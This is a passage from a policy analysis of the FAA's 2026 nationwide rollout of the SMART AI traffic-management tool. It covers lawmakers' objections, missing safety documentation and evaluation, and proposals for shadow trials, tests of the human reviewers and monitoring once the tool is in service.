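On 13 November, three days after the announcement, a technical problem led the FAA to stop departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. (the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*). *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the stop lasted more than four hours and that officials blamed ageing equipment. The FAA called the problem a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as a contributor because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

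That is a good reason to think SMART did not cause the failure, but it doesn't show how SMART performed during it. Thousands of flights were in the wrong place, and some of the 200 data streams may have been late or missing. The FAA could compare SMART's predictions for that evening with what happened. This would test SMART under unusual conditions better than weeks of normal traffic would.

### The dispute over the rollout

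At the launch, the FAA said that its staff review every recommendation, that local leaders can decline scheduling suggestions, and that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports that the FAA said in October it was still testing the tool, training employees and assessing the programme. The chief executives of United, Delta, American and Southwest praised SMART in the FAA's announcement.

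Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, said in June that the software was "commercially proven technology" that already helps major airlines. He later responded to public anxiety about the tool in an NPR interview (Rose 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*). Airlines' experience is useful evidence that the software can predict traffic and find efficient routes, but weaker evidence about the FAA's use of it. An airline plans its own flights, while the FAA has to balance every airline's flights against what controllers can handle.

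Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National, called for a suspension on the day SMART started. According to Belmore (2026), in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*, he said he had been told that controllers had no say in its design and received no training before its adoption. He wanted controller feedback and independently verified stress tests first. Beyer also cited a Politico report that airlines were privately panicking about the speed of the rollout, which fits poorly with their chief executives' praise.

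On 9 October, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and 24 other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART until it had answered their questions. They had heard from several sources that frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days before it, or not at all. They also worried about adding a new tool during a controller shortage, since overworked people are particularly prone to relying too much on automated advice. Public concern was already high after an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National in January 2025, killing 67 people.

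Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*, quotes their fear that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually means that a language model has invented something, so whether the risk is realistic here depends on which models SMART uses. That was among the lawmakers' questions on 9 October. A conventional forecasting model wouldn't invent a runway closure, but its traffic forecasts could be badly wrong.

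The FAA's statements should reassure anyone who fears that software will direct aircraft, but they do little to address the concern about overreliance because they include no figures on how often the reviewers recognise a bad plan.

### Two safety documents and an AI memorandum

Among other things, the lawmakers asked for a signed Safety Risk Management Document and details of any formal in-service decision. Both are part of the FAA's usual process for changing air traffic control.

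In a Safety Risk Management Document, a team describes a change, identifies its hazards, estimates how severe and likely their consequences are, and decides what to do about them. Managers sign it to approve the analysis and accept the remaining risk. An entry for the overfilled sector might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Reroutes send more aircraft into a sector than its controllers can handle |
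| Causes | SMART mispredicts a storm or uses old staffing data, and the reviewers do not notice |
| Possible consequence | Controllers find conflicts late, and aircraft lose separation |
| Safeguard | The local manager declines the reroute |
| Evidence for the safeguard | The share of faulty reroutes that managers declined in tests |
| Monitoring | Hourly comparison of predicted and actual traffic in each sector |

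The evidence row is the hardest to fill in and the most useful, because without it the team would be assuming that managers notice bad reroutes. The document should also estimate how much extra work a bad plan causes for controllers, and whether they can recover with the usual number of staff.

An in-service decision authorises wider use of a new system. The responsible official should have evidence that the people who will use the system have tested it in realistic conditions, that staff at each site have completed their training, and that they can manage without the system. Any unsolved problem should have a named person responsible and a deadline. FAA programmes commonly try a new system at a first site before this decision, so limited use around Washington without it would not necessarily have broken the rules, but an expansion to 22 centres without it would be much harder to defend.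 The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA's air traffic organisation or the Department of Transportation's leadership had chosen the launch date, and whether anyone had waived or shortened a review to meet it.

A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, sets a third group of requirements. It classifies AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact" and requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for operators. If SMART's plans affect how many aircraft a controller has to keep apart, the FAA would have a weak argument that SMART is exempt because it only plans traffic. The lawmakers asked for the written determination that the department would need if it had decided SMART was not high-impact.

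The FAA both runs American air traffic control and oversees its safety, so independent review matters more here than in Europe, where the regulator is separate from the service provider.

### What is missing and what is only unpublished

The FAA may have a thorough safety assessment that it has not released, possibly for security or commercial reasons. But the lawmakers had asked for one repeatedly. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART before the expansion. They asked for a reply by 30 November.

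| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A full 90-day evaluation before national use | **Missing** | The expansion came on day 50 |
| Training before the launch | Reportedly missing | Beyer and the lawmakers' sources said staff had little or none; the FAA said in October that training was continuing |
| Controllers' involvement in the design | Reportedly missing | Beyer said he had been told there was none |
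| Safety Risk Management Document and in-service decision | Unpublished | Lawmakers asked for them in October |
| Accuracy, including in bad weather and outages | Unpublished | Lawmakers asked again in November for validation data and outage safeguards |
| Rules for overriding a recommendation | Partly published | Local leaders can decline one; it is unclear who can reverse it after they accept |

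The missing evaluation is the clearest problem. The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART in Washington for 90 days, until 20 December, before using it nationwide. Ryan (2026) points out in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the FAA did not answer their questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion. The FAA may have had enough data after 50 days, or it may have changed the plan for another good reason, but it would need to explain which results justified the decision.

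Even if it had run the full 90 days, the evaluation would have been a limited test. It began after the summer thunderstorm season and would have ended before most of the winter, so it would have included few of the conditions in which a traffic plan is most likely to go wrong.

The lack of an override rule could matter within minutes. If a manager accepts a reroute at 14:00 and a controller sees a storm coming at 16:30, the controller needs to know whom to call and whether that person can stop the remaining flights. Controllers can always turn or hold the aircraft already under their control, but that adds work when they have too much to do.

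### A trial before anyone acts on the predictions

A sufficient assessment would have begun with a shadow trial. SMART would have run on live data for several months while specialists recorded its recommendations without sending them to anyone. Assessors would then have compared its predictions with what actually happened.

The order matters because acting on a prediction makes it harder to check. Suppose SMART predicts 20 aircraft in a sector that can take 16, managers reroute six, and 14 arrive. The rerouting may have prevented an overload, or some of the six might have left the gate late and missed the busy period anyway. Nobody can find out once those flights have taken another route. In a shadow trial, all 20 flights keep their original plans, so the assessors can count how many enter the sector during the busy period.

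The most important number for safety is how often SMART would have sent flights into a sector that turned out to have no room. Suppose SMART recommends sending flights into a sector 200 times during the trial, and in 10 cases the added flights would have pushed the sector over its limit. The estimated rate of harmful advice is then 5 per cent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 9 per cent. The true range is wider because a single storm can disrupt the plans for many sectors on the same afternoon, so ten harmful recommendations on one day are much weaker evidence than ten on different days. The trial should therefore continue until it has included enough stormy days, however long that takes.

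Assessors should make the same comparison for the FAA's existing forecasts. If those forecasts would have led to harmful reroutes 8 per cent of the time, SMART is an improvement even though it is wrong fairly often. If the figure is 2 per cent, the FAA would be accepting more overloads in return for shorter flights, and should say so.

They should also test SMART with missing or outdated data. If the staffing data are an hour old or the weather feed is off, SMART should either warn its users or stop making the recommendations that depend on those data. An FMDS outage needs separate attention because SMART is part of FMDS. One fault could remove both the recommendations and the information that staff would use to plan without them, much as one flight plan stopped both British systems. Command center staff would need another source of data and regular practice in using it.

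### Testing the three reviews

A shadow trial shows how often SMART is wrong but not how often people notice the errors. To measure the second, assessors could insert faulty recommendations into a simulation, as they would for a conflict-detection aid, and record how many each group of reviewers stops. The figures in this example are invented.

| Reviewers | Faulty recommendations received | Stopped | Passed on |
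|---|---|---|---|
| SMART specialists | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Command center | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Local managers | 27 | 12 | 15 |

One in four flawed recommendations reaches a controller. The command center stops only a tenth of those it receives, which suggests that its staff mostly forward what the specialists send. The FAA could give the command center staff different information to check recommendations against, or stop counting their review as a safeguard. Assessors also need to count how many sound recommendations each group stops.

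Local managers probably know their own weather and staffing best but know the least about why SMART made a recommendation. A short note listing the predicted traffic, assumed staffing and expected storm position would let them check these details against what they know. They could read it in a few seconds, unlike a full account of 200 data streams.

Controllers should also take part, although they don't use SMART directly. In a second simulation, they could work a sector that a bad plan has overfilled, with their usual colleagues and a realistic number of requests from crews. Assessors would measure workload, how late controllers find conflicts, and how soon someone restricts traffic. If controllers can manage 20 aircraft for ten minutes but restrictions take half an hour to have an effect, the FAA would have to leave more spare capacity in its plans.

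### Rejected advice and monitoring in service

The FAA has reported how many flights SMART helped to reroute, but not how many reroutes its staff turned down. The 180 flights could be 20 per cent or 90 per cent of those SMART proposed to move. Even the acceptance rate alone would not show whether managers were separating good recommendations from bad ones.

A useful record would include each recommendation, the prediction and data behind it, who accepted or declined it, when and why, and what happened to the traffic. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA keeps such records in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar system. Records of declined recommendations are especially valuable because the flights keep their original plans, so staff can check whether the congestion SMART predicted occurred, as in a shadow trial.

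The declined recommendations are not a fair sample, however, because managers tend to decline the ones that look wrong. The FAA could correct for this by withholding a random 1 in 20 of the recommendations that would only save time or fuel. It would lose a small part of the savings but learn how accurate SMART remains in service. It shouldn't withhold recommendations meant to prevent an overload.

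The FAA had originally planned to expand SMART over several months. If half the centres had used it while the other half had not, analysts could also have compared overloads, delays and controllers' workload on the same days and in similar weather. Because the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres at once, that comparison will be possible only if some centres start using the recommendations much later than others.

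The FAA should also decide in advance which results would make it restrict or suspend the tool. For instance, it could stop reroutes into a centre's airspace if, in any month with at least 200 of them, more than 2 per cent contributed to an overload. The exact figure matters less than setting it before the results arrive, because afterwards people may have a reason to defend the results.

Counts of overloads will miss problems that controllers barely contained, so the FAA also depends on staff to report them. In their November letter, the House Democrats raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. Employees who believe these reports may keep quiet even if they are inaccurate, as some of Zurich's controllers did because they distrusted their internal reporting scheme. NASA already runs a confidential reporting system open to American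 controllers, and the FAA could ask NASA to look for reports of sectors that filled up unexpectedly after a reroute, including reports from controllers who had never heard of SMART.
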